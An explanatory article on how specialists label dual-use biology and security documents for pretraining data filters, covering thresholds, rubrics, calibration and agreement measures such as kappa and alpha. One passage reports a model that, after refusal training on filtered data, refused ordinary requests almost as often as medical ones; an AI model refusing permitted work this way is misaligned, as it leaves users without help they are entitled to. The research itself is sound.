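# Expert labelling of dual-use documents and disagreement among biosecurity and security specialists

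## What are dual-use documents, and why are specialists asked to label them?

A dual-use document is a text whose contents serve legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. A paper on how an animal virus adapts to a new host helps public health laboratories prepare for outbreaks, but parts of it might help someone start one. A technical write-up of a software flaw helps administrators repair their systems, but it also helps intruders attack systems that haven't been repaired. Journal articles, lecture notes, forum answers and exam questions can all carry such information. In the life sciences, US policy has a narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for research that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to cause significant harm. DURC reviews assess research projects, while the labelling discussed here assesses texts to help decide whether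 a language model should learn from them.

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. If the collection contains weapons-relevant papers, the model learns some of what they contain. Developers can later train the model to refuse dangerous questions, or try to remove the knowledge, but anyone able to retrain the model can undo much of that work with little effort. A pretraining data filter instead removes chosen documents before the model is first trained.

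There is decent evidence that filtering training data helps. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project of the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on filtered text and then attacked them with further training on biothreat-related papers. The filtered models resisted these attacks for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering does not replace other protections.

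### One document's route through a filter

There are too many documents for people to pick out the dual-use ones by hand. The main corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used held 409,935,485 documents, and a person spending one minute on each would need about 3,400 working years. So people label a sample, and a classifier (a small program that learns from those labels) labels the rest.

Before deciding whether to keep a review article on how respiratory viruses pass between mammals in an AI model's training data, a developer needs a definition of hazard. The definition covers which topics count, at what level of detail, and under which threat model, meaning a stated assumption about who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what route. The threat model matters because a novice may learn a good deal from an article that contains nothing new to a trained virologist. A rubric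 sets out the definition with criteria and examples. Labellers use it to mark each text in a sample as hazardous or not, or to grade its hazard on a scale. A classifier trained on these labelled texts can then score texts that nobody has labelled. If the review article scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the developer would keep it with a removal threshold of 0.5 but remove it with a threshold of 0.3.

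Thresholds used in practice can be much lower than that. O'Brien and colleagues first searched for 6,178 technical terms, a step that takes little compute, and passed any document containing two or more of them to a classifier. The classifier scored long documents in chunks, and the filter removed the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. This removed 4.96% of the documents in the final, more scientific part of the training data. The same classifier with a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%, so more than half of the documents removed at the lower threshold would have been kept at the higher one.

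### What each kind of error costs

A filter can fail by keeping a hazardous text or by removing a useful one. Engineers measure the first failure by recall, the share of hazardous texts that the filter catches, and the second by precision, the share of removed texts that were hazardous. Lowering the threshold for removal raises recall but usually lowers precision.

Missed documents matter because a capable model may learn from a few examples. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied the effect of labelling errors. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. They flipped a growing share of their classifier's labels at random and trained new models on the resulting data. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective if the classifier was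 accurate to begin with, but changed little if errors were already common. Lowering the threshold for filtering text could compensate for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but more aggressive filtering also lowered performance overall.

The useful texts that a filter removes tend to come from neighbouring fields. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the unwanted subject and removed the most medical fifth of their corpus. In their largest model, loss on medical questions (a measure of how little probability the model assigns to the right answer) rose by 1.27, as intended. It also rose by 0.44 on biology questions, which they had hoped to protect, but by only 0.03 on general questions, so most users other than biologists would not notice the filter.

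*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) adds the objection that deletion is permanent and that a model never trained on the hazardous part of a field may be worse at telling dangerous questions from innocent ones. Rathi and Radford found a similar problem in a model whose training data had been filtered by removing whole documents. After they trained it to refuse medical questions, it refused ordinary requests almost as often. A model whose filter removed only individual words and word fragments did not have this problem.

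Someone has to judge how many biology papers are worth losing to avoid missing one hazardous text, because the classifier can't determine that. Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which treats the two as equally important. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter. Both choices are defensible judgments about harm.

### What published filters used instead of expert labels

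In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues described an experimental filter at Anthropic that targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They tried six ways of classifying documents, from a simple search for listed names to prompting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a "constitution", a written account of what counts as harmful. To compare the methods, they needed documents with known correct labels, which they did not have.

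So the team generated artificial documents. For harmless examples, Claude answered chemistry and biology questions from a general knowledge exam. For harmful ones, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful answered questions from WMDP, a public benchmark written by subject-matter experts to test knowledge that is a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge but isn't itself dangerous. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score on these documents, at 0.96. A much smaller model, which the team had finetuned (trained further) on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

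The ranking of the two classifiers reversed on real training data. Filtering with the finetuned classifier alone made the resulting language model worse at hazardous questions, which was the aim. When the team added the prompted classifier as a second step, the model became slightly better at them than with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that the definition of harm has nuances that labelled examples can capture but a prompt does not. They did not test either explanation. The prompted classifier's F1 score of 0.96 on artificial documents was a poor guide to how well it would filter real ones.

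The filter they chose cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove, but they do not report how many they read or what training the readers had. Reading flagged documents can reveal false alarms, but it cannot reveal hazardous documents that the filter missed.

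O'Brien and colleagues had more to start from, though perhaps less than it first appears. Their "Gold" labels came from the WMDP collections of 24,453 papers on hazard-related biology and 66,360 on general biology, which were expert-curated. But the first set includes papers that the question-writers drew on, and the second was built by sampling across biology and screening out papers by keyword. These labels therefore record how each paper entered a collection, rather than a specialist's decision after reading it against a rubric.

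The papers also looked nothing like most of the web. To widen the range, the team had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and had a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web documents. The classifier's training examples ended up with this make-up:

| Where the label came from | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Existing expert-curated collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
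| Machine rewrites of labelled papers | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |

Fewer than a quarter of the hazardous examples were original papers, and every hazard label on an ordinary web page came from Llama. The team redacted the list of hazardous topics from Llama's published instructions, which is understandable but leaves outsiders unable to judge where the boundary lay between hazardous documents and others. In the rest of the prompt, which is public, the team instructed Llama to label a document hazardous if it matched any item on the list, to do the same with borderline texts, and to lean towards that label for technical writing about COVID.

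O'Brien and colleagues published a small random sample of the documents their filter removed. One is an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Another reports on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a third is a question about how to protect commercial software from reverse engineering. The team concluded that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates". They could not say how high, because labelling enough of the real training corpus to measure accuracy on it was too hard.

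In a test on held-out labelled documents, the keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous ones at a precision of 44%. The 98% is less reassuring than it looks because the keyword search had already picked out all the Llama-labelled web pages in the test, so the test could not reveal a hazardous page that used none of the listed terms.

Filtering with these crude labels pushed the models close to chance on one version of the WMDP biology questions and left average general performance about where it was. But the filter learned what counts as hazardous from the WMDP papers, and the test of success was the WMDP questions. The results therefore show that the filter removed what WMDP covers, not that WMDP draws the line in the right place. O'Brien and colleagues say that they took the benchmark as their target without confronting the boundary problem. The test for collateral damage has a gap as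 well, because the team left virology out of the exam subsets it used to measure benign knowledge. They excluded it because it overlapped too much with the hazard questions, but it is also the field where one would expect the largest losses of legitimate knowledge.

### Has any developer published expert labels since?

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published expert-labelled documents for a pretraining filter, or figures on how often its labellers agreed. Several have said that they filter pretraining data. OpenAI reused an existing CBRN filter for an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on the EleutherAI project, calls the large laboratories "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

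The open research that followed has relied more on machine labels. Rathi and Radford took their document labels from Claude Sonnet 4, so their document classifier's F1 score of 0.941 measures agreement with Claude, not with physicians. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade the titles and abstracts of 1,000 biology preprints selected by keyword search. The model flagged 232 for dual-use or related content. The team proposes using the method to clean training corpora but acknowledges that it lacks large-scale human validation. The reliability figures compare repeated runs of the same model.

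Expert labels exist for the related task of labelling language models' answers. In *SciHazard* (2026), three experts with matching academic backgrounds independently labelled each answer. *BioDisclose* (2026) reports human labels for 250 answers, with disputes settled afterwards. An answer comes with a question, and the *BioDisclose* labellers were shown what the imagined user wanted and definitions of five critical details to look for. A web page in a training corpus has no such user, so the labeller has to imagine one based on the threat model.

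### Where specialist judgment comes in

Specialists also help write the definition. Llama's instruction to treat borderline texts as hazardous determines how a great deal of ordinary infectious-disease research is classified. Judging whether that rule is sensible requires knowledge of laboratory work, because it depends on how much the borderline papers would help someone with bad intentions. *BioTIER* (2026), a framework that sorts biological content into tiers, calls the present risk threshold "a gradient, not a solid line". It separates knowledge tied to catastrophic risk from ordinary dual-use research, and both from harmless material close to the boundary. Specialists may well disagree about which tier a given paper belongs in. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), which covers the biological data used to train biology models, argues that developers should not make such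 determinations in isolation and recommends a deliberative process.

Specialists can also supply the reference labels, which are the answers taken as correct when a filter's accuracy is measured. If a language model wrote those answers, the accuracy figure will reflect the model's mistakes. Specialists need not label the whole training set. A modest test set of real documents, drawn from both what the filter keeps and what it removes, would have given both 2025 projects the measurement they lacked. Such a set would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and questions.

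Checking the finished filter takes the same expertise. Anyone can see that a document about a basketball tournament is not hazardous, but it is much harder to tell which of two virology papers supplies a step that a novice would otherwise lack, or whether an alarming protocol on a web forum would work. The *SciHazard* experts had to explicitly separate workable harmful knowledge from pseudoscience. A labeller who cannot tell these apart will tend to judge by vocabulary, much as the keyword search does.

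## How are specialists recruited, instructed and calibrated?

Most published procedures for hiring and training specialists come from work similar to document labelling: writing test questions for language models, grading their answers, or planning imaginary attacks to see whether a model helps. A project to label training documents would need many of the same people and face most of the same problems.

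### Who is qualified, and how many are there?

Judging a dual-use document takes technical knowledge and some idea of who might attempt a technique and where they would get stuck. Published projects recruit mainly for technical knowledge. The 15 specialists who wrote the prompts for *BioTIER* have PhDs and expertise in virology, microbiology, biosecurity or another dual-use field. The *SciHazard* team used doctoral candidates in the discipline of each answer. Amazon also looked for operational experience. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), one of its outside partners had eight specialists with "operational and technological knowledge" write and refine plans for radiological and nuclear scenarios.

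These groups are small, as is the six-expert panel that checked the test tasks in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), a study of AI agents given harmful goals. General content moderation can draw on far more people. ActiveFence, another of Amazon's partners, has over 150 specialists, who wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. Small panels may reflect small budgets as much as a shortage of qualified people, but the two are hard to separate because the work is so slow. The *SciHazard* experts averaged 1.47 hours per answer, and each of two review rounds added 0.62 hours. At that pace, 1,000 documents would take about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work.

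Assigning a plain hazard label should be quicker than rating answers for *SciHazard*, whose experts had to check facts in the literature and write out what each answer would enable. *SciHazard* used its experts sparingly, to rate 173 answers. Three language models graded the severity of the benchmark's questions by majority vote, leaving only ties and refusals to people.

### Pay, vetting and conflicts of interest

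For a project before *BioTIER*, the Boston non-profit SecureBio, which produced both, sought people to write difficult laboratory questions for testing language models. According to its undated FAQ for recruits, they needed at least one year of graduate-level laboratory research, and SecureBio paid them for each completed question. It also offered $200 for recommending a specialist who later contributed at least five questions to the final dataset.

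Referrals help find people with rare expertise, but they tend to bring in colleagues. People trained in the same laboratories have probably absorbed the same ideas about which work is routine and which is alarming. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right than agreement between strangers would be. Payment per item can encourage careless work. Reviewers can spot this fairly easily in exam questions, but a careless hazard label looks the same as a careful one.

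Employment contracts shrink the pool further. SecureBio warns in its FAQ that some organisations limit outside paid work, and offers to discuss other forms of acknowledgement. These limits presumably affect government scientists most, some of whom have threat-assessment experience that university laboratories can't supply. Joining required only one document, which covered privacy, pay and similar terms. The team envisages in-depth vetting for anyone who wants access to the most dangerous tier of *BioTIER*, even established biosecurity researchers. Vetting labellers the same way would be prudent, but would leave fewer of them.

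Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field this small. Several AI firms helped fund *BioTIER*, as did the philanthropies Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving. The team states that funders had no role in the content or analysis and did not review the manuscript. SecureBio also tests models for developers. For example, OpenAI reports SecureBio's tests of the open-weight model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment rule out funding that depends on results and bar developers from controlling its research. Developers see reports before publication to identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

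There is no sign that the funding has biased any label. A more persistent problem is that the same few people define hazard in several places. SecureBio uses the dangerous prompts in *BioTIER* as one test of what to withhold from its own reports. Amazon chose its outside partners partly for their work with other developers, which is a reasonable sign of competence but makes overlap likely. If several companies adopt the same boundary, it may be only because they consulted the same specialists.

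### Keeping the material secure

Labelling also creates new hazardous material. For each answer, the *SciHazard* experts had to write a plan of at least 200 words for acting on it, then identify the missing steps and practical obstacles. This is a good way to learn whether an answer is usable, but the resulting texts may be more dangerous than the answers. Document labelling creates a milder version of the problem, because a specialist-graded list of the most hazardous pages in a web corpus would save an attacker a long search, even if every page is already public.

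The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes how widely to share information about tests of finished models in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). Under this scheme, public reports can include the research question, the broad method, the participants' expertise and the study's limitations. Fully specified threat models go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers. Private datasets stay with the developers, evaluators and security agencies that need them.

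Applied to a pretraining filter, the scheme would rightly keep the labelled documents private, and it would restrict any rubric that describes an attacker in detail. A developer could still publish how many specialists it used, what they were trained in and how often they agreed. None of this would help an attacker, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold agreement figures. According to a footnote, developers may also wish to disclose that they have excluded a category of training data, such as virology.

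Within a project, security mostly means limiting what each person sees and which tools they use. SecureBio promises in its FAQ to hide question writers' names from reviewers, which protects the writers and makes reviewers less likely to defer to an eminent colleague. Writers may not use language models to draft their questions, partly because the material might end up in training data. Under its assessment principles, SecureBio also uses canary strings, which are markers that help reveal a leak, and keeps a set of tasks that it doesn't share outside the organization.

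Compartments make it harder to keep labels consistent, however. A toxin specialist who never sees the virology documents can't tell whether both groups mean the same thing by "high hazard", so at least one person with broad access has to compare the two groups' labels.

### What goes into a usable rubric

A rubric should define its scope before it defines hazard. If one labeller ignores crop diseases because the project seems to be about human health, and another counts them, their labels will differ even if they agree about the danger. In a table of results, this can look like a deep disagreement, though a written rule would easily settle it.

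Defining the assumed attacker takes more thought. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) is a good example of how specific to be. Its specialists planned attacks in four scenarios, each with a stated type of adversary, goal and budget. Three involved a lone actor with $7,500, and the nuclear one involved a smuggler with $75,000. The organisers also distributed a completed sample plan to show the level of detail they expected. It is still hard to judge whether a text would help a lone actor with $7,500, but two specialists given that description at least have the same attacker in mind.

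In *SciHazard*, experts rated answers on three scales. Net-new risk, scored from 1 to 4, is how much an answer adds to what is already easy to find. A score of 3 means that without the answer, an attacker would need a professional background, such as a relevant degree, and days of effort. Executability, also scored from 1 to 4, is how nearly complete the instructions are. Overall harm is a single score from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.811 for executability and 0.768 for net-new risk, but only 0.568 for overall harm.

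*SciHazard* concludes that experts weigh the two components differently when they have to combine them in their heads. That is plausible, but the scales also differ in how concretely their levels are described. The levels of the two narrower scales have concrete descriptions, such as whether any remaining gaps in the instructions are critical. The levels of the overall scale read "minor harm", "moderate harm" and so on, though the experts could also consult OpenAI's safety guidelines. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better descriptions. Either explanation is a reason not to ask specialists for a single grade on a scale made of adjectives.

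Descriptions still leave borderline cases, and worked examples help with these. Annotators for *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, studied three responses for each risk category, one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline, with the reasoning for each label. The borderline example is probably the most useful, since few specialists need help with the clear ones. Short rules can also settle recurring cases. Under the *BioDisclose* rubric, a response that contains relevant technical content can't be given the lowest hazard level just because it includes a disclaimer. A document rubric could treat the safety warning at the top of a hazardous protocol the same way.

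Labellers also need a way to record doubt. In a study of web attacks described below, the researchers ran 240 web requests against test systems and marked 17 "unverifiable" because they couldn't establish the effect. The share would probably be larger among biology documents, because nobody can responsibly run the experiments needed to check them. An "uncertain" label is useful only if the rubric specifies how to handle the documents that receive it. The EleutherAI filter's instruction to treat borderline texts as hazardous is one such rule, but it leaves no record of which removed documents were dangerous and which were only doubtful.

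Doubtful items can also distort the agreement figures. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI retrieval systems, let its coders answer "not reported". It reported one agreement measure that excluded those answers and another that included them. A hazard-labelling project that dropped every "uncertain" label before calculating agreement would appear more consistent than it was.

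Finally, a written reason makes a label easier to check. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that language models give, raters had to justify the lowest and highest scores on a four-point scale. A project that labels hazardous documents might do better to require reasons for scores near the removal threshold, where a one-point difference decides whether a document stays in the training data. Specialists would often need only to name the passage that decided their score.

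### BioTIER as a worked example

*BioTIER* is a set of 542 prompts for testing whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones. Its specialists wrote and classified prompts rather than labelling documents, but it is still one of the most detailed public accounts of specialists deciding which biology questions are dangerous. The team intends the top tier to be used for filtering pretraining data as well as for refusals.

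The SecureBio team first defined three tiers. Catastrophe Avoidance covers a very small part of biology that could contribute to a catastrophe, Biomedical DURC covers dual-use research with notable potential for misuse, and Related Biology covers material that anyone should be able to read. The team divided the tiers into 53 themes and described the categories of knowledge under each. The specialists wrote prompts by hand: 249 for the first tier, 149 for the second and 144 for the third. Every prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review and receive consensus approval. The team then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and the specialists wrote more prompts to fill them under the same rules.

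The tiers sort material by what it would enable, so a single subject can fall into all three. Technical details of past weapons programmes belong to the first tier, historical release experiments to the second, and the diplomatic history of the same programmes to the third. Whether an agent is on an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins doesn't determine the tier either, since 82 of the 174 prompts involving listed agents are in the first tier and 92 are in the second. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless tier are deliberately "close to boundary", so the rubric includes examples of permitted material near the line.

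Each tier also has a recommended action. Developers should remove first-tier content from pretraining data, allow verified scientists to use second-tier content, and leave the third tier open. Asking specialists only whether a document is hazardous would merge the first two tiers. A specialist may be right to call a second-tier paper hazardous, but the team would not want a filter to remove it.

*BioTIER* does not report how often its specialists agreed before they reached consensus. It reports about 96% agreement among the three language models that classified whether a response was a refusal, but for the experts it reports only that they eventually had to approve each prompt. The team acknowledges that classifying risk involves subjective judgment and that edge cases may persist.

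The missing figure limits what others can do with the benchmark. Reviewers who must reach consensus tend to rewrite or discard contested items, so the remaining prompts are probably easier to classify than the material a filter has to handle on the web. A classifier tested only on these prompts could look more accurate than it is. Consensus also hides whether disputes clustered in one area, such as toxin engineering, or were spread evenly. A developer would want to know this, because clustered disputes would point to a definition that needs rewriting. Seven of the nine authors took part in writing, reviewing and approving prompts, so some of the agreement came from people who had designed the tiers or worked closely with those who did.

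Publishing the reviewers' early disagreement would help readers interpret one of the benchmark's results. One first-tier theme, which the team keeps anonymous for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt in it. The team calls this a blind spot in the models, and it may well be one. But the same pattern would appear if many specialists outside the project considered the theme less dangerous than the reviewers did. The team's interpretation would be much stronger if the reviewers had independently put those prompts in the first tier from the start.

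### Practice rounds and pass marks

People interpret some phrases differently even with a good rubric, and calibration is meant to expose these differences before the main work begins. Labellers independently judge a small pilot batch, compare results, discuss the differences and revise the rubric. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that the same experts then label again under the revised guide, and suggests that two rounds are usually enough. It recommends a minimum of 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, another agreement score corrected for chance.

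Specialists have to label documents independently before they compare decisions, so that there are separate judgements to compare. The *BioDisclose* annotators could not see each other's decisions or the automated label. The pilot batch also needs difficult cases, because a random sample of web pages would contain so little hazardous material that labellers could agree on nearly everything by answering "no". The *BioDisclose* team drew its responses from every predicted hazard level instead of keeping their uneven natural distribution.

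Some projects require annotators to pass a test as part of calibration. The *SafeTutors* annotators had to match at least 80% of reference labels in a pilot round. *Protection Is Not One Event* set a pass mark of 95% on a 100-item test, and all 32 coders passed. In the main work, before adjudication, pairs of these coders agreed about 90% of the time on the survey's primary classification, but only 74% of the time on a field called "evidence relation". A high score on a qualifying test evidently does not guarantee agreement on every kind of judgment.

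When specialists are tested on hazard labels, the result depends on who wrote the answers. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* certified experts once they reached a set level of agreement with lead annotators. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which covers general content safety, the authors reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves and returned work with high error rates for revision. They then inspected random samples daily to catch drift. These checks suit a team of 20 to 30 contracted annotators applying a settled policy. In a group of only a few virologists, however, one who repeatedly departs from the reference labels may have noticed something that the project leaders missed.

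The number of calibration rounds also matters, because a team can keep holding meetings until agreement looks high enough. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) avoided this by allowing only one recalibration, declared in advance. Two annotators independently judged 120 records of AI agents at work and agreed on 65% of them for one of the questions. After one meeting and a revised guide, they labelled all 120 again and agreed on 74%. The improvement was modest, but the team stopped there as planned.

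### What calibration did in the web-payload study

*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger rise in agreement. The study covered web attack payloads, the pieces of text in a web request that carry an attack. Its main set had 240 items, 40 of them harmless. Three security specialists used a 0-to-5 scale to rate explanations of what each payload was meant to do, and separately graded the payload's severity from 1 to 5. The rise was in agreement about the explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about hazard labels.

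In the first round, the specialists worked independently, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 for the explanations, depending on the pair of specialists. Sun and colleagues then tied the scores to firmer descriptions of accuracy, completeness and sensitivity to context. The specialists rated the items again in a second round with feedback and discussion, and agreement was almost perfect. A fourth specialist later checked the results. For these checks, the team reports an intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between numerical scores and on which 1 also means perfect agreement.

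| Stage | Explanations of intent | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| First independent round | kappa 0.22–0.41 | kappa 0.71–0.80 |
| After firmer descriptions | kappa 0.53–0.65 | not reported |
| After feedback and discussion | kappa 0.93–0.97 | not reported |
| Fourth specialist, main set | correlation 0.854 | kappa 0.820 |
| Fourth specialist, validation set | correlation 0.589 | kappa 0.860 |

Sun and colleagues describe the 0.93–0.97 figure as convergence and do not offer it as evidence of reliability, because the specialists had by then discussed their differences and settled on final labels. The rise to 0.53–0.65 is a better estimate of the improved rubric's effect, although the specialists were rating items they had already seen.

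The fourth specialist's check of 200 main-set items supports the final scores fairly well, but the check of the validation set gives weaker support. That set contained 180 new records, many from real firewall alerts, which two experts had labelled and calibrated. When the fourth specialist checked 60 of them, the correlation for explanations fell to 0.589. Part of the fall could be an artefact, because correlation drops when most items receive similar scores. But the average gap between the fourth specialist's score and the settled one also grew, from 0.18 to 0.33 points, which is still small on a five-point scale.

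Agreement on severity grades, by contrast, was already above 0.7 before any calibration, and it held up on both sets when the fourth specialist checked them. This is probably because the severity levels refer to concrete consequences, from harmless probing to full control of a system. Severity is also much closer to a hazard label than explanation quality is, so the severity results are probably more useful to anyone designing a document rubric. They suggest that well-described levels can produce much of the agreement before specialists meet to calibrate.

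### Shared understanding or shared habit?

After enough discussion, labellers may agree because they understand hazard in the same way, because they remember how the last argument ended, or because the most senior person in the room won it. Anonymous expert rounds exist partly to prevent seniority from deciding the outcome. Agreement scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but testing with new documents and new labellers can help.

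Coders sometimes agree well on new material after calibration. In *SciEval* (2026), two coders rated school science lessons and at first agreed on 61% of their ratings. After calibration they rated the same 29 lessons again and reached a kappa of 0.724, though memory alone might have produced that score. They then reached 0.858 on the full dataset of 221 lessons. Their decision rules evidently worked beyond the practice set, at least for the two people who had developed them together.

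Sun and colleagues report a less encouraging result. Two experts used the same three criteria to rate 192 explanations written by language models. Their weighted kappa on completeness was only 0.235, though a final round of calibration had earlier produced near-perfect agreement on all three criteria. Almost all the scores were within one point of each other, and most explanations scored very highly, which depresses kappa. Still, the experts gave identical completeness scores only 52% of the time. The original panel's agreement about completeness did not carry over cleanly to a new kind of text.

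Comparing new annotators with experienced ones can show how much of a calibrated standard was written down. In *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), annotators labelled emotion in the speech of patients with Alzheimer's disease. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.094 in the batch before a workshop to 0.313 in the batch after it, and the team credits the workshop with building "shared intuitions". The team then moved on to a comparison group without holding another workshop. The experienced annotators listened for changes from each speaker's usual manner, while one new recruit described relying on the guidelines for 90% of the decision.

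This gap between the discussion and the written rules matters for a pretraining filter. Like the new recruit, a language model prompted with the rubric has the written rules but not what was said in the meetings. A classifier trained on the specialists' labels can pick up some of what they left unwritten, including their mistakes. Anthropic's team suspected something similar of its own two classifiers.

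Specialists can also agree on a label that is wrong, and security specialists are better placed to catch such errors because they can often test their judgments. Sun and colleagues could run most of their payloads on test systems and see what happened. Biologists can't check a hazard label by trying the protocol, so a panel with a mistaken belief about what a novice could manage may never find out. Calibration would spread that belief among the panel's members and raise their agreement score, even though the labels were wrong.

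A document-labelling project could test, at modest cost, whether its specialists agree out of shared habit. It would keep one qualified specialist out of every calibration meeting, then give that person the finished rubric and a batch of documents that no one had discussed. The other specialists would label the same batch independently, and everyone would mark the passage that decided each label. If the outsider's labels matched the others' but the marked passages differed, the rubric would still need revision, because people who agree for different reasons are likely to disagree on the next unfamiliar document.

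## How is agreement between labellers measured?

The project needs a measure of agreement to compare the outsider's labels with the panel's. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of documents to which two labellers gave the same label. Every project should report it, but it is a poor basis for comparing projects because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who guess at random between "hazardous" and "harmless" will agree half the time, or a third of the time with three equally likely grades. Chance agreement is even higher when nearly all the documents are harmless.

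### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, a measure for two labellers, removes the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of documents on which the labellers agreed, and C is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. For yes-or-no labels, C is the product of the two labellers' rates of "yes" plus the product of their rates of "no".

Suppose two specialists read 1,000 documents. Both flag 10 as hazardous, each flags 10 more that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 970. They agree on 98% of the documents. Each flagged 2%, so C, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9608, and kappa is only about 0.49. Now suppose hazardous documents are common: both specialists flag 490, each alone flags 10, and neither flags 490. They again agree on 98%, but C is now 0.5 and kappa is 0.96.

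Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) offers a way to interpret the lower figure. When one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one labeller's rare labels that the other labeller also gave. In the first example, each specialist flagged 20 documents and 10 of these were the same, so the share is 0.5. The 970 documents that nobody flagged hardly affect kappa.

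Kappa can vary widely at the same rate of agreement, depending on how common each label is. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, describe two labellers who agree on 90 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.80 if the two labels are equally common, and −0.048 if one label is so rare that the labellers never agree on it. In an example with real data from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners gave 53 of 60 eyes the same "breeding yes" or "breeding no" rating, but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 were "yes". Rebalancing the agreed ratings to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77.

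Statisticians disagree about whether kappa should discount agreement on a common category. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that it should not, because experts may agree that most cases are of one kind by recognising them correctly. The paper also objects that kappa's chance model assumes labellers always guess, which real labellers do not do. Artstein and Poesio reply, in effect, that labellers show they can tell two categories apart only by agreeing on the rare one.

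For a pretraining filter, Artstein and Poesio have the better argument. Although a virologist who clears 970 web pages isn't guessing, almost anyone could have cleared most of them. The developer needs to know whether specialists pick out the same hazardous documents, and in the first example they did so only half the time. It is safest to publish all four counts (flagged by both, by each alone, and by neither) so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

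In the survey *Protection Is Not One Event*, percentage agreement was higher on one coding question, but kappa was higher on another. When pairs of coders decided whether each of 824 papers belonged in the survey, they agreed on 92.4%, with a kappa of 0.64. When they classified the main outcome measured in the 118 papers that qualified, they agreed on 89.8%, with a kappa of 0.87. These figures imply chance agreement of about 79% for the first question and 23% for the second. Most papers did not qualify, so "no" was usually the right answer to the first question, whereas the second offered seven main categories. The two questions also covered different sets of papers, so the rarity of qualifying papers alone doesn't explain the gap.

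### Grades, scores and missing labels

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a five-point hazard scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that counts larger disagreements more heavily. It equals 1 − D / E, where D is the average size of the observed disagreements and E is the average size expected by chance. The project has to choose how much weight each gap gets. If the weight is the distance between grades, a four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. If it is the square of the distance, the four-point gap counts sixteen times as much. A weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the project states its weights.

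Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

α = 1 − D / E

The main difference lies in E. Kappa works out chance from each labeller's own habits, while alpha pools everyone's labels. Alpha also allows any number of labellers. For two labellers and yes-or-no labels with none missing, the formula in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, comes down to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (h × s)

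where n is the total number of labels, d the number of documents in dispute, h the number of "hazardous" labels and s the number of "harmless" ones. For the example with rare hazards, this is 1 − 1,999 × 20 / (40 × 1,960), or 0.49, which matches kappa to two decimal places.

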